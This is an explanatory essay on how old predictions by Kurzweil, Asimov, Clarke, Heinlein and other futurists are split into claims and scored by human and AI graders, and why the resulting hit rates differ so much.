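# Grading old predictions: how past forecasts are scored and what the scores say about AI forecasts

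## Choosing forecasters and turning their words into checkable claims

Retrospective grading means judging predictions that were not written to be scored, after their dates have passed. A grader breaks a book or article about the future into claims, each a single checkable statement with the date by which it was to be true. The grader then decides which claims came true and computes a score, most often the hit rate, which is the share of graded claims judged correct. Some of the interest in the method comes from the debate over AI. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned one of the main gradings. The reasoning, according to Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, was that if past futurists could see fifty years ahead, people should give more weight to forecasts about superintelligent machines.

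Forecasters who grade themselves tend to get flattering results. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces one of his own tallies, in which he rated 89 of the book's 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94%. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided the forecasts for 2009 into 147 predictions and counted 127 of them (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Another futurist's blog post, *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, rates 66% of its author's forecasts from the 1990s as correct and 22% as "essentially correct". Armstrong (2013), an outside grader, concluded in *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50% for his 1999 book.

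Part of the gap comes from who decides what a prediction meant. Kurzweil had forecast that the average household would have more than a hundred computers. His 2010 essay cites an estimate of about 30 embedded computers per home, adds three dozen for the car, and marks the claim "essentially correct". It marks his claim that personal computers are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as fully correct, partly because people carry phones and music players in their pockets. He was stricter about his prediction that a company "west of the Mississippi" would pass a trillion dollars in market value. PetroChina briefly did so in 2007, but he marked the prediction wrong because he had meant Microsoft. Still, readers cannot easily tell a fair interpretation from a generous one when forecasters grade their own predictions.

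In three projects, outsiders graded forecasters' old predictions. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and then, in 2020, his predictions for 2019. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which Armstrong wrote with Sotala, analysed 95 predicted dates for the arrival of AI. In 2022 Arb Research, the consultancy Karnofsky hired, graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The same year, the software engineer Dan Luu graded predictions by well-known futurists, including Kurzweil.

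In a forecasting tournament, the organisers first write the questions and fix each one's closing date, then ask for probabilities. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments, in which every question came with a complete set of non-overlapping answers, such as a state's borders staying the same, expanding or contracting by a given date. This makes scoring mechanical. Some tournaments use Brier scores (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 on that question if it happened and 0.64 if it did not.

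Tournaments are a slow way to test long-range forecasts. Most forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead, and a new experiment on forecasts of ten years or more would take at least ten years to produce results. Retrospective grading can test long-range forecasts now, because the years have already passed. But the grader has to reconstruct the questions from the forecaster's prose, whereas a tournament organiser would have written them in advance.

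### Whom to grade

Armstrong chose a single book by Kurzweil, whose forecasts could be graded because he had attached a year to them. They also offered a test of his theory that technology advances exponentially. Armstrong graded everything in the book that he could identify as a prediction for 2009, so he didn't select for hits or misses within it. But the choice of book was biased, because Kurzweil was famous by 2013 and few people would think of testing a 1999 author whose forecasts had been forgotten. The results also can't be generalized to other futurists, since all the claims come from one person with one theory of progress.

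For the Arb project, Karnofsky wanted people who had thought reasonably hard about technologies somewhat like AI and who were not famous for having been right. He vaguely remembered hearing of a "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase and took the names that came up. Arb then scored only the three writers' nonfiction, not the fiction that had made them famous.

This does not remove selection entirely. One reader of the results objected that writers come to be considered great decades after they publish, and that a writer whose futures looked absurd by then might have been passed over. The reader's example was C. S. Lewis, whose space trilogy now seems ridiculous as a picture of other planets. The objection is plausible, but the selection cannot have been very strict. Clarke's *Childhood's End* remains a classic even though one of its twenty-first-century characters has to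 visit a specialist library to identify a star from its catalogue number, and Heinlein kept his reputation despite having the weakest forecasting record of the three. Treating the three as amateurs is perhaps a bigger problem. Asimov wrote a great deal of popular science and was a well-known commentator on the future, so his record is weaker evidence of what a casual guesser can do than the label "science fiction writer" suggests.

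Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which included Kurzweil, Buckminster Fuller, Michio Kaku and Alvin Toffler. Such a list favours people who are good at publicity and may well underrate quieter forecasters, but somebody else had drawn it up for another purpose, so Luu's own opinion of anyone's accuracy played no part in it. Every futurist he graded from the list did badly. To learn what good forecasters do differently, he added some he remembered as having been right: the programmer Steve Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan, and Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft.

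Luu acknowledges that this second group could introduce quite a few biases. He chose these people because they had succeeded, then looked for what they had in common, which in most cases was detailed knowledge of their field. Engineers with equally detailed knowledge who made confident but mistaken forecasts in the same years would not have come to mind. Because those failed experts are missing, the comparison can suggest that expertise helps but cannot measure by how much.

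### Finding the predictions

After choosing the forecasters, graders have to find what they predicted. Most arguments about long-range forecasting skip this step. Muehlhauser found these arguments almost purely anecdotal. People who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few old predictions that look prescient, and people who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly. If a writer made 200 predictions and 40 came true, an admirer could list only hits and a critic only misses, and both lists would be accurate. Graders need the full set of predictions to work out that the writer was right 20% of the time.

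Kurzweil makes the same complaint about his critics. One of them listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the others. The complaint is fair, and his own essay at least goes through all 147 predictions.

Arb's search was the largest of the three. The team gathered digital copies of as many of the three writers' books, essays and interviews as it could, and the resulting 475 files covered about a third of their nonfiction. It used pattern-matching to flag likely predictions and also read through text to find more. The project took about eight weeks, and Spicer says data collection took five of the eight person-weeks of labour. The sample is large but not random. Texts available in digital form are more likely to be ones that people kept reprinting, and if editors prefer essays that have aged well, the sample will make the writer's record look somewhat better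 than it is.

People and machines disagree about how many predictions the same text contains. Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, gave one Asimov article from the *Toronto Star* to two OpenAI models of 2024, both long since superseded. GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions across runs, even with its settings fixed to reduce randomness. The reasoning model o1 was steadier, at 12 to 17. In a representative run, the model found 15 predictions and Arb had found 14, but the model's 15 corresponded to only ten of Arb's. It missed the other four, including a space station and a return to the Moon, which it had probably merged into neighbouring predictions about space.

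### Fixing the claim

A sentence in a book becomes a checkable claim when a grader can say what would make it false, and by when. Muehlhauser gives examples from a study that Open Philanthropy commissioned. One forecast, from 1972, was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Another, from 1980, was that world population would rise 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. A grader can check both against the measured figures.

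Other forecasts in the study use terms too vague to grade without guesswork. One from 1964, "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", doesn't define how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Another from that year predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The network that became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions.

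A grader can mark a vague prediction without settling what its author meant if every reasonable reading turns out true, or every one false. It helps to write the readings down before checking the facts, since hindsight makes some of them look inevitable. In a companion post on method, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong tests a prediction by asking whether a person in 1999 who believed it could have used it to do better than a person who did not. "Two mighty towers will fall" fails this test because, although its meaning seems obvious after September 2001, beforehand it could as well have referred to two institutions or a Tolkien film.

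Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of people aged 14 and over in the United States at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. A 1980 forecast was for 400 cities to pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the sources gave figures for some years and not for 2000, so grading it still took some guesswork. Muehlhauser notes that long-range forecasts are especially prone to this problem, because an agency that measures something when the forecast is made may have stopped measuring it by the due date. A grader should record such a claim as uncheckable rather than false, because the forecaster isn't to blame for the gap in the statistics.

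Graders need a rule for hedged sentences, because a statement that something "may" happen is compatible with any outcome. One of Arb's readers asked why its data showed Asimov predicting in 1990 that permanent space cities would exist within ten years. Arb reread the passage, and the firmest statement it found was that by the year 3000 it "may well be" that Earth is a small part of the human realm. It moved the entry to a list of unresolved claims. Leaving such statements out is safer. A grader who keeps them should treat them as flat assertions whether or not the event happened, because otherwise the forecaster gets credit if it does and no penalty if it doesn't.

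A missing date creates a similar imbalance, because an undated prediction can be proved right but never wrong. Sometimes the context supplies the date, as in Kurzweil's chapter describing 2009, where every prediction can be read as a claim about that year. The grader still has to decide how late a prediction can come true and count as correct. Armstrong allowed two years, reasoning that Kurzweil had forced many forecasts into a ten-year format. Kurzweil wants more leeway. He has bet that a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029, but argues that if one does so in 2033 his vision will still have been "essentially correct", since his critics expect it to take centuries or never happen. That argument has some force as a claim about who understood the future better, but a grading rule needs a fixed limit, and Kurzweil doesn't offer one.

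Graders cannot reliably recover probabilities that a forecaster left out. Muehlhauser notes that a forecaster who is right half the time should be graded very differently depending on whether the forecasts were made with 90% or 50% confidence. Old books seldom state their authors' confidence, and when they do, they use words like "likely" and "possibly", which cover an enormous range of probabilities. Some researchers have proposed inferring a probability from the wording, but Muehlhauser wanted to see more validation before relying on it. Without probabilities, a grader can report a hit rate but cannot measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. Spicer therefore considers a Brier score inappropriate for texts like Asimov's.

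### Splitting and dependence

Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in his forecasts for 2009 in one tally and 147 in another, while Armstrong divided the same text into 172. How a grader divides the text affects the score. For example, Kurzweil wrote, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel," and a little further on, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." Armstrong listed these as two claims, and one of the volunteers marked the first false and the second true, for a score of 1 out of 2. A grader who read them as a single claim about the road system of 2009 would mark it false, for a score of 0 out of 1.

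Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* disagreed about whether "A, though B" should count as one prediction or two. One argued that it makes two separate claims. Another replied that the second part only clarifies the first, because anyone who says that intelligent roads serve mainly long-distance travel has already implied that local roads are ordinary. The second reader has the better case here. If intelligent roads do not exist, local roads must be conventional, so if the first claim fails, the second is almost certain to be right. Counted separately, the pair could hardly score less than 1 out of 2. A workable rule is to count a clause separately only if it could reasonably have been true or false once the rest of the passage is settled.

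Kurzweil himself counted the road passage, including a third sentence about sitting back while the car steers, as one prediction and marked it wrong. He counted a single sentence, which said roughly that government access to people's files had made unbreakable encryption popular, as two predictions, both correct. He counted three adjoining remarks on buying, renting and sharing digital media as three predictions, all correct, but a five-sentence passage on talking software assistants as one, "partially correct". He also merged some pairs of correct sentences, so these cases do not establish that he tilted the score deliberately, but they show how splitting and merging could tilt it. Suppose one passage has four correct sentences and another has four wrong ones. Splitting both gives 4 correct out of 8 and merging both gives 1 out of 2, which is 50% either way. Splitting the correct passage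 and merging the wrong one gives 4 out of 5, or 80%.

Even consistent splitting can count one mistake more than once, because claims often depend on one another. Armstrong told his volunteers to judge each statement alone, and illustrated the rule with an invented forecast of a terrorist attack on a given day, followed by the statement that 4,006 people would die in it. If no attack takes place, both statements are false, and one mistake is counted twice. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 include a real example. He predicted that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available, that it would be popular for medical examinations and sex, and that people would often prefer it even with a partner close by. The technology failed to appear, so the claims that depended on it could not come true either.

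Dependence between claims can inflate a score just as easily. A forecaster who expects computers to keep getting faster can predict it separately for laptops, supercomputers and software, and get several hits for one correct idea. For the same reason, a count such as 172 overstates the evidence. If most of the claims follow from a dozen underlying trends, the score is about as uncertain as one based on a dozen independent predictions.

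Graders can mark a dependent claim as not applicable when its premise fails, or give the whole passage a single verdict. Either method lets a forecaster add detail to a false premise without lowering the score further, whereas judging every sentence separately lowers the score heavily for that detail. Since no rule is neutral, the grader should choose one before looking at any outcomes and, for long passages, publish the score under both ways of counting.

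## Judging each claim with several graders

Two careful people can grade the same claim differently. In an early test, Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen claims that Kurzweil had made for 2009. He found five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and could not classify one. A reader who regraded the sample put Kurzweil's success rate at 10–20%. The reader thought Armstrong was willing to call a claim "weakly true" if most of it was right, but wanted every part to be basically right. The reader's standard is close to a strict reading, which counts a claim as correct only if all of it came true as written and on time. Armstrong recruited more graders because one person's standards can change a score this much.

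### Armstrong's two studies

In both studies, volunteers marked each claim on a five-point scale: 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false.

For the 2009 claims, Armstrong recruited volunteers on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in AI and rationality, and on a Reddit forum about futurology. Eighteen people signed up and nine returned verdicts. Each volunteer received the 172 claims in a different random order and started at the top, so the claims they didn't reach were a random selection rather than the last ones in the book. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* were to decide for oneself what words like "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and to give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt. Trivial claims such as "Computers will get faster" still counted as true.

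The nine volunteers produced 531 verdicts, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a second group, working in parallel on the volunteering site Youtopia, was much harsher, with 30% of its verdicts true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

The Youtopia group covered all but one of the 172 claims, so an unusual selection of claims can't explain the gap. But its members chose which claims to grade, and most claims got only one verdict. They also weren't given the instruction to judge each claim apart from its neighbours, so a grader who had just rejected Kurzweil's intelligent roads might also have rejected his remark about conventional local roads. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They gave the Youtopia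 result less weight because the group didn't use randomisation or blinding.

For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong divided the book's forecasts for 2019 into 105 claims and collected 3,078 verdicts from 34 graders, 24 of whom graded every claim. He told them to judge the world as it was in 2019. They did the grading in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic had just moved most teaching and many meetings online, which made some of Kurzweil's claims look truer than they had a few months earlier. The table's breakdown for 2019 comes from *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, a Slashdot news item about the study. The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

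| Verdict | Claims about 2009 (nine volunteers) | Claims about 2019 (34 volunteers) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil's predictions scored much lower over twenty years (24%) than over ten (42%). Some of the drop may come from the grading rules, since Armstrong allowed the 2009 claims two extra years to come true and gave the 2019 claims none, but this probably explains only a small part of it.

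### Where graders disagree

Armstrong measured disagreement about a claim by the standard deviation of its verdicts, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. It is 0 if every grader picks the same number. It reaches its maximum of 2 if half pick 1 and half pick 5, because every verdict is then 2 away from the mean of 3. Verdicts spread evenly over all five options give √2, or about 1.4.

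Across the 105 claims about 2019, the standard deviation ranged from 0 to 1.7 and averaged 0.97. A claim that half the graders called weakly true and the other half weakly false would score 1, so the typical claim drew about that much disagreement. All the study's verdicts together have a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is close to what graders would have produced on each claim by answering at random in the same proportions. The graders agreed more than they would have by chance, but by less than one might hope for questions about the recent past.

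Some of the disagreement comes from the scale, because Armstrong never defined the line between "false" and "weakly false". In his instructions for the 2019 study, he gave the example of a forecast that a major pandemic would strike in 2018, which he rated "false or weakly false" because of the date. Two graders who followed this example could agree on every fact and still differ by a point.

Graders disagreed more about claims that used words of degree. The widest spread was for the claim that "computation in general is everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer "is rarely an issue". Graders could reasonably differ over what counts as "everywhere" or "rarely", and over for whom it would be an issue. The next widest spread was 1.6, for the claim that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories such as hard disks. Armstrong considered this simply false, since hard disks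 were still in use. Some graders may have read "fully" as loose emphasis and asked whether most new computers no longer used them.

More than 46% of graders chose "cannot decide" for a third claim, Kurzweil's statement that "it is now fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. One reader pointed out that anatomists had known about distinct brain regions for centuries, and suggested that Kurzweil had included the sentence only to introduce the next ones. Armstrong replied that he had extracted everything phrased as a prediction, without judging whether it was trivial.

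Graders could have picked "cannot decide" for this claim because they found "fully recognized" vague, didn't know the neuroscience, or saw no prediction to grade. In each case the answer is recorded as a 3, which counts as halfway between true and false when the scores are averaged. A separate "not a prediction" option would have kept non-predictions out of the average.

All the graders agreed on only five claims, and they judged all five "false". Two were about three-dimensional phone calls realistic enough to fool people about who was in the room, and three were about the artificial sense of touch. Graders can more easily agree that a technology doesn't exist than that it has become "routine" or "widespread", so they are more likely to be unanimous about false predictions than about true ones. The claim closest to a unanimous "true", with a mean of 1.3, was that the existence of a human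 underclass would still be an issue.

One reader had warned Armstrong that somebody would probably remember the scale backwards and use 5 for the truest claims. The unanimous verdicts also show that no grader did this throughout, because anyone who had would have marked these five claims 1.

Open Philanthropy describes a panel that rated technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. As with Kurzweil's claims, the graders differed greatly on how many had come true. The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

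### From verdicts to a score

The percentages in the table are shares of all individual verdicts, pooled across claims and graders. They are easy to misread as shares of claims. For example, Slashdot reported that the graders had "categorized just 12% of Kurzweil's predictions as true", although they had not jointly decided on any prediction.

Luu accuses Karnofsky of the same misreading and calls the pooled total a nonsensical number. He prefers to combine the graders' verdicts on each claim into a single score. When he averaged the verdicts on each of the 105 claims and rounded to the nearest category, only three claims (about 3%) were "true" and 32 were "false". He also objects to adding "weakly true" to "true", as Karnofsky did, because on a strict reading anything short of true is a miss.

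A small example shows how far the two methods can diverge. Suppose four graders judge three claims.

| Verdicts | Mean | Rounded mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.75 | 2 (weakly true) | 2 |
| 1, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 (weakly false) | 5 |
| 1, 4, 5, 5 | 3.75 | 4 (weakly false) | 4.5 |

Three of the twelve verdicts are "true", so the pooled share is 25%, yet no claim's mean rounds to true. Luu is right that a pooled share doesn't show how many claims came true. But no mean rounds to false either. Three of the four graders called the second claim false, and the fourth grader's verdict moved its mean to "weakly false".

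The same thing happens in larger groups. If 26 of 30 graders mark a claim true and four mark it false, the mean is 1.53, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging therefore moves claims away from both ends of the scale. In the 2019 data, it cuts the share of claims rated "true" from 12% to 3% and the share rated "false" from 52% to about 30%, leaving 70 of the 105 claims in between. Anyone who quotes Luu's 3% as the share of claims that came true should add that, by the same method, fewer than a third were false.

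The median, the middle verdict when all are in order, is less affected by a few dissenters. It gives the second claim in the table a clear "false", which seems right. The third claim's median is 4.5, so the method needs a rule for ties. The median also hides how large the minority was. A claim that 16 graders call true and 14 call false gets a median of 1, but if two of the 16 switched to false, the median would be 5. For claims as divisive as the one about students' computers, the spread is more informative than any single score. Armstrong published each claim's mean, standard deviation and share of "cannot decide", but readers have to calculate the medians from his spreadsheet.

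Luu goes too far in calling the pooled share nonsensical. If every grader judges every claim, the pooled share of "true" equals the share of claims that the average grader marked true. In the 2019 study, the average grader marked about 13 of the 105 claims true. The graders often disagreed about which ones, which is why so few claims have a mean near 1. The pooled share is a reasonable measure of how generous the graders were overall, but we need a per-claim score to tell which predictions succeeded.

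This defence depends on the graders having judged nearly the same claims. They skipped claims arbitrarily less often than Luu suggests in his objection. Ten of the 34 graders did not finish, but only four skipped claims partway through their lists. The other six worked down their randomly ordered lists and stopped early, so the claims they missed were a random selection. Armstrong recalculated the totals without the four and found that they were the same to two significant figures.

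The 2009 data are much sparser. Luu counts eight graders and 506 verdicts and says that Armstrong graded every claim. Armstrong reports nine graders and 531 verdicts, and the person who graded all 172 claims was a volunteer, Olivia Schaefer. Luu may have missed a grader who gave 25 verdicts.

The correction makes little difference to his main complaint that about three verdicts per claim are too few. If graders disagreed about as much as in 2019, the mean of three verdicts has a standard error of roughly 0.97/√3, or 0.56, which is more than half a category. With 29 verdicts per claim, the average in the 2019 study, the standard error is 0.18. Schaefer also supplied almost a third of the 2009 verdicts, so her standards could have dominated the total. Armstrong checked for this by averaging over graders instead of verdicts, and the percentages changed by only about one point. The overall figure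 of 42% is therefore a fairly reliable summary of what these nine people thought, but the verdicts on individual claims are not reliable.

### Who the graders are

Adding graders reduces random error but not errors the graders share. Most of Armstrong's volunteers probably came from LessWrong and related communities. Luu doubts that their combined judgement means much, because readers of such forums often upvote comments that are plainly wrong. This comparison is loose, since voting for a comment takes a second and can reflect the mood of a thread, whereas these graders worked through a list on their own. Still, they didn't have to cite evidence for their verdicts.

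Either the graders or Kurzweil could be biased. One reader of the 2009 results suggested that graders may mark true claims false because they don't know how widely the latest technology has spread. The same reader suggested that Kurzweil may overestimate how widespread technologies are, in which case the graders would be right and the 86% he gave himself would be too high.

The graders also knew whose predictions they were grading. In *Checking Kurzweil's track record*, the call for volunteers for the 2009 study, the organisers expected people to recognise the predictions as Kurzweil's once they began researching them. One reader declined to take part partly because he already had a mildly negative view of Kurzweil's predictions. Others with strong opinions may have taken part anyway.

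Another reader proposed a test for bias in the graders. Half of them would see the original claim, such as that a technology would be ubiquitous, and the other half would see its opposite. If 60% agree with the first version and 60% with the second, the graders are agreeing too readily with whatever they read. In its own project, Arb checked the graders' answers and offered a bounty to anyone who found a mistake. A bounty works well for factual errors but less well for disputes about what "everywhere" means.

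### AI models as graders

AI models could make this kind of grading much cheaper. In Spicer's 2025 test on the Asimov article, the model and Arb both scored ten of the same predictions. On Arb's three-way scale, they agreed on seven, and where they differed the model's score was usually harsher. With only ten claims, the true rate of agreement could be from about 35% to 93%. Spicer expects that more examples in the prompt would raise agreement to around 90%. That would make the model better at imitating Arb, but not necessarily more accurate about Asimov, because Arb's scores are also judgement calls.

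The AI researcher Karpathy (2025) ran a much larger project, *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking to grade commenters in 930 discussion threads from December 2015 on how well their views had held up. The run took about an hour and cost about $58. The prompt asked for a letter grade for each person and for awards for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments. It did not ask the model to list claims or dates, so a good grade could reflect an accurate forecast or just a sensible remark. The model could also see usernames, some of which belong to well-known engineers. Karpathy found the results very interesting to browse, but he reports no check of the grades against human judgement.

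The best measurement of accuracy so far comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), in which AI agents wrote forecasting questions and later decided how each had turned out. An expert forecaster checked a random sample of 100 questions and found four wrong answers. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. (The estimate is 5/102 rather than 4/100 because the calculation starts from the assumption that every error rate is equally likely.) The result is encouraging, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. But the questions were written for scoring, with named sources and fixed dates. Kurzweil's predictions came with dates but no named sources, and the widest disagreements among Armstrong's graders seem to have been over loose words such as "everywhere" and "fully".

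The agents did worse at recognising questions that had no valid answer. The expert found three that should have been annulled because the necessary data were unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The system identified only one of these questions. Three cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the weakness would matter for grading old predictions, where statistics are often missing and human graders chose "cannot decide" about a tenth of the time.

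The expert took an average of 13 minutes to check each question, even with help from AI. At that pace, one person would need almost 23 hours to grade Kurzweil's 105 claims about 2019. Armstrong's unpaid volunteers probably spent far less time, so many of their verdicts may be quick impressions.

Running a model 30 times on each claim would cost little, but the runs could all repeat the same mistake. In the 2026 study, agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro would not have annulled any questions on their own. All five annulments came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on disputed questions. Sending only disputed claims to a second model or a person misses the mistakes that all the runs share, so a human grader should also check a random sample of the claims on which the models agree.

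## Why hit rates differ, and how to allow for difficulty

Graders who agree on every verdict can still report different hit rates if they treat claims that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong differently. Two forecasters with the same hit rate may also differ greatly in skill if one made harder predictions. Arb's grading of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein is useful for studying both problems because it includes a difficulty rating for each prediction.

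### Arb's verdicts

According to Spicer, Arb gave a prediction 2 points if it was "unambiguously right", 1 if it was "ambiguous or near miss" and 0 if it was "unambiguously wrong". The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5 by guessing how far it departed from conventional wisdom at the time. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* lists the levels: 1 was already generally known, 2 was the expert consensus, 3 was speculative but on trend, 4 was above the trend or oddly detailed, and 5 was "prescient, no trend to go off".

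Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally assigned these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Arb could then mark them wrong, but by a deadline the author never set.

The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left the middle category out of his hit rates. The last column shows the hit rates if every prediction in that category counts as wrong.

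| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the middle category | Hit rate if the middle category counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Giving half credit for the middle category, as Arb's points system does, produces scores of 45%, 47% and 34%. These are similar to Karnofsky's figures because the three writers averaged close to half a point per claim on their other claims.

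All three were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy or culture. Leaving out predictions graded as ambiguous or near misses, Asimov got 73% of the purely technological ones right and 32% of the others. Clarke got 51% and 40%, and Heinlein got 41% and 19%. Asimov's 73% comes from only 15 predictions, though, and would fall to 48% if the eight technological predictions left out were counted as wrong.

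Arb offered readers $5 for every cell of its spreadsheet that it changed because of their criticism. One reader objected to the verdict on Heinlein's 1949 prediction that a "giant radar net" run by an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked the prediction right, apparently because of autopilots and a US Air Force airborne command post. The reader took Heinlein to mean that a central computer would actively control the planes. In a 1980 follow-up, Heinlein was still arguing that computers should handle all routine takeoffs and landings. Arb agreed that its verdict was wrong. It had caught the mistake earlier but corrected it in the wrong copy of the data. It changed the verdict to "ambiguous" and offered the reader $10.

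The reader would have called the prediction a full miss, which seems right because no such system existed. Grading it as wrong rather than ambiguous lowers Karnofsky's hit rate, which excludes ambiguous claims.

The same reader thought Arb had been too harsh on another line, Heinlein's claim that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D." (cash on delivery). The reader took this to mean that the technology would be ready once somebody paid for it, but Arb took it to mean cheap travel for ordinary consumers and kept its verdict of "wrong".

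In *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, fellow science fiction writer John C. Wright regraded twenty of Heinlein's predictions from a 1950 magazine and judged them "both bold and accurate" on the whole. Karnofsky called Heinlein's record "pretty unserious and inaccurate". Part of the difference may come from Wright's scale. He gave his second-highest grade to predictions that were accurate without being a bull's-eye, and whose opposite would seem absurd. That rule favors safe predictions, because their opposites nearly always seem absurd.

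### Near misses and strict readings

Luu would count near misses as wrong, just as he would the "weakly true" verdicts on Kurzweil, and leave out only the ambiguous claims. Suppose a grader finds 30 claims right, 30 wrong, 20 near misses and 20 ambiguous:

- Leaving out both middle groups gives 30 out of 60, or 50%.
- Counting near misses as wrong and leaving out ambiguous claims gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.
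- Keeping all the claims in the total gives 30 out of 100, or 30%.

Arb put near misses and ambiguous claims in one category, so we can't calculate Luu's preferred figure from the published counts. It must lie between the two hit rates in the table, which are 35% and 44% for Asimov. Graders could avoid this problem by recording near misses separately. Luu sees some value in giving credit for near misses, but considers that a different exercise from scoring predictions as written.

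He also disputes some of Arb's "right" verdicts. Arb gave one to a statement that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well" be used to the fullest, and another to a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sports less interesting. Neither is a prediction, so Arb should have left both out.

Luu would also not score predictions that a current trend will become somewhat stronger, such as one that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent. This rule seems too strict. The pollution claim was easy, but it could have been false, and a grader who drops easy hits while keeping bold misses will make the forecaster look worse than the full record does. It would be better to keep such claims and rate them as easy. Luu accepts that the three writers scored well above the futurists in his own survey, even with near misses counted as wrong.

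Luu graded those futurists alone, using a strict reading:

- He gave Kurzweil 4 out of 59 (7%).
- He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for roughly the first half of *Visions*, a 1997 book.
- He gave Patrick Dixon 10% for *Futurewise*, a 1998 book.

Several others got no proper score. Alvin Toffler and *Megatrends* author John Naisbitt made predictions that were mostly too vague to score. Most of Jacque Fresco's and Gerard O'Neill's predictions were for dates still in the future, and Luu found too few predictions by Buckminster Fuller to score him.

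Dixon's 10% would be lower if a prediction also had to come true for the reason given. Luu gave him credit for correctly predicting that people serious about protecting their data would back it up online. Dixon's reason was that a backup would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks, but portable disks that held about 50 times as much were already common.

The programmer Steve Yegge, one of the people Luu added from memory, scored 4.5 out of 9, or 50%, on predictions he made in 2004. Luu estimates that Yegge would get 7 or 8 out of 9 if his predictions only had to be right about the general direction. Most of the predictions looked only five to ten years ahead, which should have made them easier, but Luu notes that the futurists generally scored far below 50% even on short-range predictions.

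### Why Kurzweil's scores differ

Graders have given Kurzweil very different scores. In the table, the doubtful hits are those Kurzweil himself called "essentially correct", those Armstrong's volunteers called "weakly true", and three claims that Luu left out but thought one could arguably include. The volunteers' figures are shares of all their verdicts combined.

| Grader | Year the claims were due | Clear hits only | With doubtful hits |
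|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 78% | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 27% | 42% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 12% | 24% |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 11% |

The largest gap is between the scores that Kurzweil and the volunteers gave his predictions for the same year. It is 44 points if doubtful hits count and 51 if they don't, so the choice of whether to count them can't explain it. The graders judged the facts and the wording differently, and they divided the text into different numbers of claims. The volunteers' score was 15 to 18 points lower for predictions due in 2019 than for those due in 2009. Leaving out doubtful hits lowers each grader's score by 4 to 15 points.

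Luu's score differs from the others in several ways. He used a list from Wikipedia that Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in support of the 86% figure. Many of its entries combine several claims, which makes them hard to get right on a strict reading. For example, Luu rejected the prediction that people in 2009 would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because people were using only the book-sized ones. An entry with three independent parts, each with a 60% chance of being right, has only a 22% chance of being right as a whole.

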